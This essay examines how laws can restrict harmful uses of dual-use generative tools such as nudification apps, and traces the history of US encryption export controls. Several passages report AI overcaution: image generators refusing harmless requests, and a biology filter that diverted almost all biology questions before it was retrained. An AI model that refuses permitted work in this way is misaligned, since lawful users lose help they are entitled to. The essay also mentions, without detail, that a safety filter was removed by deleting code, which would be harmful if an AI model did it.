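# Regulating generative capabilities that have both beneficial and harmful uses

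## The problem: one capability, lawful and harmful uses

A generative capability is a system's ability to produce new images, sound, text or code on request. Such capabilities are usually dual-use, meaning that the same function serves both lawful, useful purposes and harmful ones. Lawmakers who want to stop the harmful uses have to decide exactly what to forbid, and to whom, when the software works the same way for everybody.

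An image editor that can change a person's clothes has both lawful and harmful uses. A dress designer uploads a photograph of a consenting model and tries a dozen fabrics on her before cutting any cloth. A satirist dresses a finance minister in a barrel and braces and posts the result on budget day. A schoolboy uploads a classmate's holiday photograph and asks for the same picture without the clothes. This last use is called nudification, which means using software to turn a picture of a clothed person into a realistic picture of that person undressed, and it no longer takes any skill. CBS News' *AI "nudify" apps that can digitally undress any photo pose back-to-school risk* (2026) warned parents about ordinary school photographs, and Banerji (2026), in *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared*, reported that many educators know little about the danger.

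Lawmakers have to work out whether a rule aimed at the schoolboy can leave the designer and the satirist alone. Governments have tried several ways of restricting harmful uses of a technology while allowing lawful ones, from the United States' export controls on encryption in the 1990s to the European Union's ban on nudification systems, which has applied since 2 December 2026.

### Six points of control

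A rule can act at any of six points of control: the tool, access to the tool, the creation of an output, its labelling, its publication, and its removal. They occur in roughly that order, and at the later points people know more about the user, the picture and the purpose.

A rule on the tool forbids or limits making, selling or exporting the software. It applies before anyone has used the software to make a picture, so the regulator has to predict how many uses will be harmful and how valuable the rest will be. This is easy for a program with one purpose. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) mentions DeepNude, an application for removing the clothes from people in photographs, as a capability that society should prefer not to exist. The prediction is much harder for a general program, partly because a harmless program may need very little change to become a harmful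 one. The paper's other example is MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that normally penalised toxic molecules. Two researchers changed a 1 to a 0 and a 0 to a 1, ran the program for a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, and got a list of more than 40,000 toxins.

A rule on access leaves the software lawful but limits who may use it. The regulator, or the company acting on its orders, must know who the customer is and something about what that customer is likely to do. Anderljung and Hazell suggest identity checks, lists of known scammers, and closing the accounts of people who break the terms of service. That may work fairly well for laboratories and companies, which have records, but a fourteen-year-old with a phone has none. Access rules also need someone to control access, and no one can do that for an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, run and modify. In early versions of the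 image generator Stable Diffusion, users could switch off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

Creation is the first stage at which there is a request to check, and then a picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes how a current image editor does this. One check screens the request before it reaches the image model. A second model examines the uploaded picture together with the text, to catch malicious edits, and then examines the finished image before the user sees it. These checks can establish much about what a picture shows, but not whether the person in it consented, and for swimwear or lingerie consent may be the only difference between the designer's upload and the schoolboy's. A legislature can also make creation itself a crime, but the police then have to find out about something that happened on one person's phone.

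Labelling rules require whoever makes or posts a synthetic picture to label it. The regulator needs to know only whether software made or altered the picture, not why. OpenAI attaches a standard record of origin, C2PA metadata, to its images and adds an invisible watermark, Google DeepMind's SynthID. Anderljung and Hazell favour measures of this sort because they barely affect lawful use. But a label only helps against deception, so it does not help the classmate if everyone in the school already knows that the picture of her is fake.

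A rule on publication punishes people for showing the picture to others. By then it has a caption, an audience and a date, and an investigator can ask the person depicted whether she agreed. The investigator still has to trace whoever posted it. With political material, a court may also have to decide whether viewers would think the picture was real or a joke, which is easy to misjudge.

The last kind of rule, removal, orders a platform to take a picture down, usually after a complaint. To judge the complaint, the platform must know whether the complainant is the person shown and whether she consented. With a short deadline and thousands of complaints, staff cannot investigate each one. Deleting on request is easier, but it also lets ministers have pictures they dislike taken down.

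Anderljung and Hazell conclude that later intervention is usually better targeted, since it can take account of what a person made and how they used it. They think earlier restrictions are justified where later ones do not work well enough, where the harm is large, or where a restriction can target the misuse precisely. Nudification seems to meet the first two conditions, because a picture can spread through a school in an afternoon and a court cannot undo that, but it is harder to restrict nudification precisely.

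### Over-reach and under-reach

A rule over-reaches when it stops or punishes lawful uses, and under-reaches when it misses the harmful uses that prompted it. A good part of the problem is arithmetic, though people tend to discuss it as a matter of drafting.

Suppose that an image service receives 1,000,000 requests and that 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly refuses only 1% of the rest. It stops 950 harmful requests and misses 50. It also refuses 1% of 999,000 lawful requests, which is 9,990. Of the 10,940 refusals, about 91% are errors. The same filter gives a very different picture on a service where 10% of requests are harmful:

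| Out of 1,000,000 requests | 0.1% harmful | 10% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 950 | 95,000 |
| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 5,000 |
| Lawful requests refused | 9,990 | 9,000 |
| Share of refusals that are errors | 91% | 9% |

The filter is no better in the right-hand column, and a lawful user there still has a 1% chance of being refused. The difference is that the share of harmful requests has changed. If p is the harmful share of requests, c the share of harmful requests that the filter catches and f the share of lawful requests that it refuses, the proportion of refusals that are errors is f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + cp]. For this filter, more than half of refusals are errors when fewer than about 1 request in 96 is harmful. So a filter that would be sensible on a site that advertises nudification can be wrong in most of its refusals on a general image editor.

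Whether 91% is too high depends on how much harm the errors do. Anderljung and Hazell propose multiplying a value ratio (how many misuses there are for each use, and how bad a misuse is compared with the good of a use) by a targetedness ratio (how much better the intervention catches misuse than it spares use). With the figures above, and assuming that a refusal prevents the whole harm or the whole benefit, the filter does more good than damage if one harmful request is more than about ten and a half times as bad as one lawful request is valuable. A fake nude of a schoolgirl seems to easily meet that threshold when the lawful request is one more try at a neckline. The threshold is harder to meet when the lawful request is a campaign cartoon on the eve of a vote.

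The calculation also treats every request as separate, which makes the filter look more effective than it is, because the schoolboy can reword a refused request and try again. If each attempt had an independent one-in-twenty chance of getting through, he would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in fourteen attempts. Anderljung and Hazell suggest judging users by their pattern of requests over time, which would help catch these repeated attempts.

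Real filters have the same problem. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested four image generators, one of them in two versions, on 1,800 harmless requests that sounded dangerous and 1,785 harmful ones. Two of the generators refused a harmless request for a tutorial on blowing things up with fireworks in the video game Minecraft. On harmless requests touching on private individuals, refusal rates ranged from 0% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 to 88% for the web version of DALL-E 3. Across models and subjects, greater safety against harmful requests went with more refusals of harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. The researchers deliberately kept harmless requests that another model tended to refuse, so the rates describe borderline cases and are a poor guide to ordinary traffic. The generators are also old by now.

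Newer figures cover only failures to block harmful requests. OpenAI reports that its September 2026 editor still displayed an unsafe image for 1.09% of requests its testers designed to break the rules, and for 0.52% of the sexual ones. It does not report how often the editor refused harmless requests, so outsiders have to guess at that rate.

A company may also choose to restrict too much. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the AI developer launched its model Claude Fable 5 with a filter that diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model, because help with a biological weapon could be catastrophic, while a misdirected homework question is merely annoying. Anthropic retrained the filter in August 2026, and diversions fell by about 85% in its tests, while the filter still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. If those results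 are right, Anthropic later chose to allow most of what the original filter had diverted.

### Chilling effects, asserted and measured

Counts of refusals cover only people who asked. A chilling effect is what happens to the others: they give up lawful conduct because they fear that a rule might be applied to them. The satirist who has heard of a new deepfake law and draws the minister by hand instead, or not at all, appears in nobody's statistics. (A deepfake is a realistic image, video or sound recording, made or altered by software, that shows a person doing or saying what they did not.)

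Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978) is the classic account of the chilling effect. Schauer traced the effect mainly to fear of legal punishment and to the uncertainty of legal proceedings, in which an innocent person may still lose, or win at ruinous expense. He conceded that his assumptions about human behaviour were "most likely unprovable". A chilling effect is hard to prove because it consists of things people did not do. A plaintiff who claims to have kept quiet may be telling the truth, but would have reason to say so even if it were false. Surveys are slightly better evidence, but what people report about their own caution online often does not match their behaviour.

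In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) tested whether news of government surveillance deterred people from reading about terrorism on Wikipedia. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's leaks about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Penney tracked monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles matched terrorism keywords on a Department of Homeland Security monitoring list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". The study used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend line before the event and another after it, then estimates the sudden jump between the lines and the change in slope. If the leaks had frightened readers, views should have dropped at once and perhaps kept falling.

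Average monthly views fell from about 2.78 million to 2.25 million, or roughly 19%. In the fitted model, the immediate drop was over 30%, or just under 25% without the article on Hamas, which drew very heavy traffic during two wars in Gaza. The monthly trend also reversed, from a gain of about 41,000 views to a loss of 26,000.

Wikipedia as a whole also lost about 15% of its views that June. For the 30 articles that raised the most privacy concerns among 415 survey respondents, Penney found a drop of 26%. Views of a comparison group of articles on domestic security agencies fell by about 19% in one version of the analysis, a drop that was not statistically significant, and views of articles on infrastructure fell by 2%. Subtracting the general dip leaves a drop of about 11 percentage points for the sensitive articles and 4 for the security ones. That is still an effect, and only the sensitive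 group showed a lasting change in trend, but it is much smaller than the headline 30%. Penney had no true control group, could not tell where readers lived or whether they read the same material elsewhere, and had no data after August 2014. Nobody had faced prosecution for reading an encyclopedia either, so Schauer's fear of punishment probably explains only part of the result.

Measuring a chilling effect requires a count of lawful activity from before the rule, a comparable activity that the rule does not affect, and data over a long enough period afterwards. Most claims of chilling lack at least one of these, so they are unproven, though they may be true.

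Having no rule can silence people too. In the abstract for *Fear and Free Speech* (2025), which appeared on LexBlog, law professor Helen Norton points out that people also speak less when a speaker makes them fear for their safety. A girl who takes down every picture of herself after the schoolboy's prank has given up lawful conduct out of fear, and a full account of the harms has to include hers.

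### The legal tests

In the United States, most of these disputes depend on the First Amendment, which protects pictures and films as well as words. Courts first ask whether a law is content-based, meaning that officials must look at what a work says or shows to know whether the law applies. A ban on fake videos of election candidates is content-based, so it faces a stricter test than a content-neutral law, such as a limit on loudspeakers after ten at night. A few kinds of speech, including defamation, fraud and true threats, have little or no protection, and governments often argue that harmful fakes belong in this group.

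Content-based laws outside those categories face strict scrutiny, the hardest test in US free speech law. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Courts usually accept protecting children or elections as a compelling interest. Laws tend to fail the least-restrictive-means requirement, because a challenger can point to a narrower option, such as a label or a lawsuit by the victim.

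Under the overbreadth doctrine, a court strikes down a whole law if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech relative to its legitimate reach. *Chill* (2026), in the *Texas Law Review*, explains that the doctrine rests entirely on the fear of chilling protected speech and that, unusually, it lets people defeat a law on behalf of others even when the state could lawfully punish their own conduct. The schoolboy could therefore, in principle, get the law struck down on the satirist's behalf.

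Vagueness is a separate defect. A law is too vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, which is unfair to them and lets the police choose whom to target. The rule against vagueness applies to all criminal law, but courts enforce it more strictly when a law affects speech, because people who are unsure what is forbidden also avoid lawful speech.

A facial challenge is a lawsuit against a law as written, rather than against one application of it. If it succeeds, nobody has to obey the law, whereas a win against a single application may protect only the person who sued. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws on social media, the Supreme Court repeated that it disfavours facial challenges and told lower courts to consider the full range of a law's applications before ruling on one. *Chill* argues that facial relief should be the norm in speech cases. This matters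 most for broad laws on tools, which have so many applications that listing them all is a serious obstacle.

A plaintiff must first have standing, which requires a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the law causes and a court can remedy. Whether self-censorship counts is unsettled. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) and *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), both about surveillance, the Supreme Court held that a merely "subjective" chill was not enough. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), it let a political group challenge an Ohio ban on false statements about candidates because the group faced a credible threat of enforcement. *Chill* finds no consistent principle behind these rulings. In practice, a satirist who can show a credible threat of prosecution has a fair chance of being allowed to sue before publishing.

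Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal statute of 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that somebody else provided. It overrides inconsistent state law, but it does not block federal criminal prosecutions or intellectual property claims. State rules on publication and removal therefore run into Section 230 when they apply to the platform as well as the person who posted the picture. The statute does not protect a company that is even partly responsible for creating the content. With a generative tool, the schoolboy supplies the photograph and the instruction, but the company's model generates the body, and lawyers disagree about whether Section 230 protects the company.

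European courts instead ask whether a restriction is proportionate. Under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limit on a right must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and pursue a genuine public aim or protect the rights of others. It must also be suitable for that aim, go no further than necessary, and do no more harm than good. The European Convention on Human Rights has a similar test for limits on expression. Judges applying these tests weigh the classmate's right to private life against the satirist's right to expression, without a presumption against content-based laws, so a ban that would probably fail in an American court may survive in a European one.

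### Four questions for any such rule

- What do the words cover? This includes the point of control, the definitions, the exceptions, and whether the designer and the satirist fall inside them.
- Who can enforce the rule, with what evidence and against whom? A prosecutor, a victim with a lawyer and a platform's complaints desk will catch different people.
- How do people evade it? They may go abroad, download an open-weight model, reword the request or leave off the label.
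- Which lawful uses stop, whether through refusal, punishment or fear, and has anyone counted them?

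## United States export controls on encryption, 1991 to 2000

Encryption scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key can read it. A program combines the text with the key, a secret number, by following a fixed series of mathematical steps called an algorithm. Banks use encryption to move money, hospitals to send records, and armies and smugglers to hide their plans, and the program works the same way for all of them. From the early 1990s to January 2000, the United States tried to keep strong encryption from its adversaries by restricting export of the software, which meant regulating the tool itself, the earliest point of control.

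### Why key length mattered

Anyone who intercepts an encrypted message can try one key after another until readable text appears. If the algorithm is sound, no other method is much faster, so the safety of the message depends on how many keys are possible. Each extra bit in the key doubles that number. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many, and a 128-bit key has 2^128, a number with 39 digits.

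Public contests showed how long it took to find keys of these lengths. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, took eight days to find a 40-bit key from the export version of the Netscape web browser, using about 120 workstations and two larger computers. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found another 40-bit key in three and a half hours with some 250 machines. Volunteers who pooled thousands of computers over the internet took 96 days to find a 56-bit key in 1997. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found one in 56 hours with a machine it had built for less than $250,000.

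Spies had needed far less equipment than that to break a 40-bit key. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2000) estimated that in 1992 one personal computer could do it by the crudest methods in about a month. The table scales that estimate, and the 56-hour result, to the other key lengths.

| Key length | Possible keys | One personal computer of 1992 | The 1998 machine |
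|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | about a month | 3 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | about 5,500 years | 56 hours |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 2.6 × 10^25 years | 3 × 10^19 years |

American agencies had been reading foreign communications for decades and expected to lose some of that access if strong encryption spread. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the best-known lawsuit over the controls, Judge Fletcher quoted a State Department official on the uses of encryption that worried the government, including military messages from battlefields, ships and submarines, and the communications of terrorists and drug smugglers.

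Diffie and Landau describe a less obvious worry for agencies that intercept messages in bulk. The agencies' equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. If hardly anybody encrypts, an encrypted message stands out and the equipment records it. If a large share of people encrypt, even with weak keys, the equipment cannot pick out the interesting messages and its disks fill up. The agencies therefore had a reason to care whether people with nothing to hide used encryption, because their encrypted small talk and invoices would make the interesting messages harder to find.

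### Software as a munition

The United States had two export control systems. The Commerce Department controlled dual-use goods, weighing military risk against trade, including whether foreign suppliers would fill any gap left by a ban. The State Department controlled weapons through the US Munitions List, which covered items the government regarded as inherently military. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), the list included most encryption hardware and software with keys of more than 40 bits. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, strongly influenced the licensing.

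A munitions licence had to name the product and the actual customer. This suited a company selling radar to an air force, but software companies sold through shops and resellers and often did not know who their customers were. Approval took weeks or months, often longer than a business took to choose a whole computer system. The law also took no account of whether the buyer could get an equivalent product elsewhere, so officials refused any sale they judged militarily unwise.

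"Export" also covered posting encryption software on the internet, since a foreigner might download it, and giving controlled technical data to a foreigner inside the United States. The National Research Council noted that the government had used the technical data rule to restrict academic research at open scientific meetings in the United States.

Officials used strength to distinguish civilian encryption from military encryption. In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, on quick export approval for products that used either of two RSA algorithms with keys of no more than 40 bits. Strength was easy to measure but a poor guide to purpose. As Diffie and Landau point out, a system good enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer looks the same as one good enough for a top-secret message. The limit even excluded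 the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit system that the government itself had adopted in 1977 and recommended to American business.

### PGP, and code printed as a book

The best-known investigation was of Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer with no background in cryptography. In 1991 he released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, a history of the encryption disputes from the think tank New America, write that PGP was posted only on American sites but that foreign internet users got hold of it anyway. The Justice Department began investigating Zimmermann for possible export violations in 1993, and a federal grand jury in San Jose spent more than a year on the case. The government dropped it in 1996 without bringing charges or giving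 a reason.

Diffie and Landau suspect that a book contributed to it. MIT Press, the publishing arm of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had printed PGP's source code, the text that programmers write and can read. A program called a compiler must translate source code into object code, a string of ones and zeros, before a computer can run it. MIT Press set the text in a typeface designed for scanners so that readers could easily get it back into a computer, and the government did nothing.

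In 1994 Phil Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* and a floppy disk containing the source code printed in Part Five of the book. The department replied that the book could be exported anywhere but the disk needed a licence. Karn sued under the First Amendment, and a judge dismissed his claims in 1996.

In the late 1970s, when university researchers began publishing important work on encryption, the NSA tried to control what they could print. Foley (2019), in *Regulating Contested Reality*, recounts that by 1980 the Justice Department had concluded that the arms export rules were unconstitutional when applied to publications. The government settled for a voluntary scheme in which researchers sent their papers to the NSA for comment, and turned its attention to products. Printed code could therefore be exported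 freely, while code on disks remained controlled. The Commerce Department kept this distinction when it took over most encryption exports in late 1996, though it reserved the right to control printed code that a scanner could easily read.

PGP's company tested that reservation in 1997. In *The History of Code is Free Speech*, Gene Hoffman (2020), who then ran the company's business development, recalls that it printed the full source code of its new version as a book, again in a scanner typeface. At a meeting, he gave a fellow enthusiast a copy in a FedEx box. The box went abroad, and a few days later the delivery slip appeared on a Swedish website. Commerce Department agents interviewed the company's lawyer and, two weeks later, told him that selling a book was not illegal. Hoffman also credits the book with getting encryption off the Munitions List, but President Clinton had already ordered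 that change in November 1996.

The rule on disks stopped only those foreign adversaries who could neither scan the printed code nor find someone to type it. It was a more serious obstacle for people like Karn who asked permission first. Kehl and colleagues quote John Gilmore, a founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who in 1994 described a continuum from a book about cryptography, through printed code and code on a disk, to a machine that only encrypts. Nobody knew where on this continuum the right to export ended. Gilmore thought the government benefited from the uncertainty because people who had the right were afraid to use it.

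### Bernstein's case

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, partly as a political argument. The Munitions List covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which reduce a file to a short code that cannot be turned back into the original. Bernstein thought this distinction absurd, and Snuffle showed how to build an encryption system around a hash function. The source code took up fewer than four printed pages and omitted the hash function itself, so it could not encrypt anything as written.

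In 1992 Daniel Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, his encryption algorithm. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for the source code, a set of instructions in English, and an academic paper containing his analysis and equations. It conceded that he could publish the paper without a licence only in June 1995, after he had sued.

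Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled for Bernstein three times. In 1996 she held that source code was speech under the First Amendment, and then that the State Department's licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before speaking). In 1997 she held the same of the Commerce Department rules that had replaced it. She thought that exempting print but not electronic text made "little or no sense", according to MTSU's First Amendment encyclopedia entry, *Bernstein v. United States Department of States*. She also found that the rules covered even ordinary scholarly work, such as teaching a class, speaking at a conference or writing to a colleague online.

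In May 1999 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld her ruling by two votes to one, on narrower grounds. Fletcher's opinion rests on *Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), a Supreme Court case about licences for newspaper racks. Under that case, a person may challenge a licensing scheme as written, without first applying for a licence, if the scheme gives officials wide power to favour some speakers over others and is closely enough connected with expression to create a real danger of censorship.

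The first condition was easy to meet because officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", and they had no more specific guidance.

Fletcher also had to decide whether source code was expression. The government hardly disputed that cryptographers used it to explain their ideas to one another, but argued that code differed from a recipe or a blueprint because it could control a computer directly without conveying anything to a person. Fletcher answered that source code cannot run until somebody compiles it, and that programmers write it partly for other people to read. She added that if any trace of function removed the First Amendment's protection, the government could license ordinary speech as soon as computers began to obey spoken commands.

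The scheme then failed because it lacked the required safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court had required that any such restraint last only a short, fixed time and that a court be able to review it promptly. Commerce had 90 days to decide an application or pass it to the President, but the President had no deadline. Internal appeals only had to finish within a reasonable time, and no court could review the final decision.

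The court ruled only against a licensing procedure. It did not decide whether Congress could ban the export of strong encryption outright, or whether a licensing scheme with clear criteria, short deadlines and access to a judge would be constitutional. It also expressly left open the status of object code, the form in which most people buy software.

Fletcher found that the rules had chilled scientific expression, but the evidence is mixed. Peter Junger, a law professor who had brought his own lawsuit, swore that he had censored his work for fear of breaking the rules. Software vendors had told the National Research Council that they kept quiet about the licensing process because they were at the mercy of its officials. Junger and the vendors had a stake in the outcome, and nobody counted the papers or programs that people withheld. Bernstein's correspondence is stronger evidence, because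 for three years the department claimed authority over an academic paper and later admitted it had none. By contrast, the National Research Council saw no long-term chilling effect from the voluntary review scheme, under which the NSA had asked for few changes.

On 16 September 1999 the White House announced that it would drop most of the controls. Two weeks later Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, ordered a rehearing before a larger panel of the court and withdrew the May opinion against the controls. The rehearing never took place. After the new regulations appeared, the government asked the court to declare the dispute moot, and the court agreed. Judge Patel's order against the controls had been on hold throughout the appeal, so it never took effect.

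### Junger's case and what "code is speech" means

Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University and wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed a licence. The department said he could export the first chapter of his textbook on paper, but would need a licence for an electronic copy if it contained the controlled code.

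The trial judge ruled against Junger, reasoning that source code's function outweighs its expressive content. In April 2000 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed. Chief Judge Martin (2000), in *Junger v. Daley*, compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment protects source code as a means of exchanging ideas about programming, and that courts should consider what the code does when deciding whether a particular regulation is justified.

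For that later stage, Martin chose intermediate scrutiny, which is much easier for the government to pass than strict scrutiny. A regulation can survive if it furthers an important interest and the government shows that the harms are real and that the rule will materially reduce them. He added that national security can outweigh free speech. Because the rules had changed in January, he sent the case back to the trial court. He did not decide whether the old or new rules were lawful.

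Campaigners summarized these cases with the slogan "code is speech", which overstates the rulings. After Martin's ruling in April 2000, one appeals court had held that the First Amendment protects source code, and another had said something similar in an opinion it later withdrew. Neither had ruled on object code or held that the government may not regulate software. The Supreme Court had not considered the question.

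Later courts gave more weight to what code does. In 2001 the Second Circuit considered a case about a website that had posted a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. The court accepted that programmers communicate with one another through both source and object code, but it upheld the federal ban on distributing the program because the ban targeted the program's ability to unlock discs.

The most recent ruling concerns 3D-printed guns. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a working plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to send digital instructions that may be used to 3D-print a firearm to residents who are not licensed gun manufacturers. The company sued, arguing that all computer code is protected speech. In February 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit rejected that argument in *Defense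 Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026).

In Krause's analysis, a court first asks whether the First Amendment covers an activity at all, and only then whether it protects the activity against a particular law. The First Amendment may cover code, but a court cannot assume that it does, and the amendment does not cover code with a purely functional purpose. Anyone invoking the First Amendment must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. Judges should consider the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose, and what it conveys.

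Krause also rejected Martin's comparison with music. She reasoned that a score has no purely functional use, whereas code can make something happen simply because somebody wrote it. Nor did she think code earns First Amendment protection just because it can communicate an idea. She borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who observed that robbing a bank is a very instructive way to teach someone to rob a bank, but nobody has a First Amendment right to do it.

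Snuffle would probably pass Krause's test because it was an unfinished program that a scholar wrote to make a point to other scholars. The outcome is less clear for shrink-wrapped encryption software, the kind of product that the export controls mostly affected.

The ruling did not settle whether gun files are speech. Defense Distributed's complaint listed many types of file without explaining what each did or which ones the statute restricted. Some were plain text about federal gun laws, which the statute does not restrict. The company had declined the trial judge's offer to let it add detail, so the appeals court upheld the dismissal.

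Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) nevertheless saw the decision as improving technology companies' chances of constitutional protection for their code, provided judges find the code expressive enough. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates is covered without any further showing, and argues that the appeals courts now disagree. According to the Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), New Jersey at first chose not to reply, then filed its opposition on 25 November after the Court asked for a response. The Court had not acted on the petition by the start of December.

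### Foreign supply

The lawsuits were about whether the government was allowed to control encryption software. Industry mainly argued that the controls did not work, since foreigners could get strong encryption from other foreigners. The standards and the mathematics were public, and Foley notes that foreign firms built their own versions of DES.

Congress had accepted the principle behind this argument in 1969, when it recommended that officials consider foreign availability when licensing exports. But the munitions rules that covered encryption took no account of foreign supply. When encryption moved to the Commerce Department, the new regulations denied it the exception given to other software that was already available from foreign sources. Encryption also did not qualify for the exceptions for publicly available software and the results of basic research.

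In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published a study that Congress had requested. It found that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. It recommended looser controls and said that products containing DES should be easy to export. Thirteen of the panel's sixteen members had security clearances and several were former officials, and opponents of the controls had expected it to back the administration.

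The fullest count of foreign encryption suppliers came from the Cyberspace Policy Institute at George Washington University in June 1999. Kehl and colleagues report that the institute found more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries outside the United States, and judged the products' average quality comparable to that of American ones. This is strong evidence that a determined buyer, such as a foreign ministry or a well-organised smuggling ring, could get strong encryption. But the number of suppliers is weak evidence of how many people had it on their computers, because most people use whatever comes with the software they already have, and in the 1990s that software was usually American.

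### What lawful users paid

American companies that wanted to sell abroad could remove the encryption from a product, weaken it, or make two versions. Apple, Microsoft and Lotus made separate foreign versions with either no encryption or "export-grade" encryption. The typical American computer company earned more than half its revenue abroad, according to Diffie and Landau. Two versions were expensive to maintain, had to work together, and showed foreign customers that they were getting the inferior one. Many companies therefore sold the weak version to everybody, so Americans often got weak encryption too, even though the rules did not restrict them.

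Estimates of the lost sales are much less solid. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute projected losses of between $35 billion and $95 billion over the next five years. That range is wide, and the institute was not neutral, having joined a brief in Bernstein's case. The government liberalised exports soon afterwards, so nobody could check the forecast against events.

Online commerce grew quickly despite the controls. Bernstein, by then a well-known cryptographer, wrote on his blog, cr.yp.to, in 2024 that Amazon's revenue rose from $15.75 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999. He also wrote that in the late 1990s, 95% of connections using SSL, the protocol that secured web pages, were limited to weak 512-bit RSA encryption. (RSA needs much longer keys than ordinary encryption because attackers can break it by factoring a large number, which is far quicker than trying every key.) The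 controls made online shopping less secure, but Amazon's figures suggest that shoppers did not wait for them to end. Kehl and colleagues nonetheless credit the end of the controls with helping to start the internet economy.

Some of that weakness lasted long after the rules ended. To serve both markets, engineers had built browsers and web servers that could use either full-strength or export-grade encryption and agreed on one at the start of each connection. After 2000 nobody needed the weak option, but many programs kept it. In March 2015 researchers described an attack called FREAK, in which an attacker on the same network intercepts the opening messages and requests export-grade encryption from the server. The server sends a 512-bit key, and a browser with the flaw accepts it without having requested one. The attacker breaks the key, which took hours by 2015, and can then read passwords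 and other private data. The flaw affected traffic between Apple or Android devices and at least hundreds of thousands of websites.

In May 2015 researchers described a second attack, Logjam, which exploited export-grade keys in a similar way. Engineers had written the export-grade option only because of the export rules, though they could have deleted it at any time in the previous fifteen years. Many of the people at risk in 2015 had been children when the rules ended.

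### The case for the controls

The controls may not have been meant to deny strong encryption to every enemy of the United States, though they look like a failure by that standard. The law professor Michael Froomkin wrote in 1996 that a major goal of American policy was to stop strong mass-market cryptography from becoming widely available abroad. The reason was that widespread encryption would hinder bulk interception. An agency that collects millions of messages can tolerate a few hundred people using PGP, and may even find them easier to spot, but it would have far more trouble if every copy of a popular email program encrypted by default.

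Measured against that goal, the policy did rather well. For most of the period between PGP's release in 1991 and the new rules of January 2000, ordinary foreign buyers of American browsers and office programs got weak encryption or none. Diffie and Landau opposed the controls, yet they call them "remarkably effective" at reducing the use of cryptography at home as well as abroad, and judge that the broader post-war policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years.

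It is hard to say how much of the delay the controls caused. Diffie and Landau also blame the difficulty of building encryption into communication systems, the expense of setting it up, and its limited usefulness until nearly everyone has it. Strong encryption was legal in the United States, but demand there was too low to make separate domestic versions worthwhile. The benefits of the controls are just as hard to measure, because the value of the messages that the agencies went on reading is secret. The Economic Strategy Institute said that the controls had "no discernible impact on national security", but as an outside body it lacked the information to judge this.

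If the aim was to keep ordinary traffic readable, as this defence implies, then the rule could not leave lawful uses alone. It worked by keeping encryption weak for shoppers, patients and companies. The agencies intended this over-reach, or at least were content for other people to bear its effects.

### The retreat, 1996 to 2000

The government relaxed its controls slowly and at first attached conditions. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, a device for telephones that would encrypt calls with an 80-bit key while federal agencies kept a copy of the key, but few customers wanted it. In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore announced that companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop systems with "key recovery", which would let the authorities obtain the keys. In November an executive order moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce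 Department's control. Some of the State Department's licensing staff moved to Commerce as well, so many people doubted that much would change.

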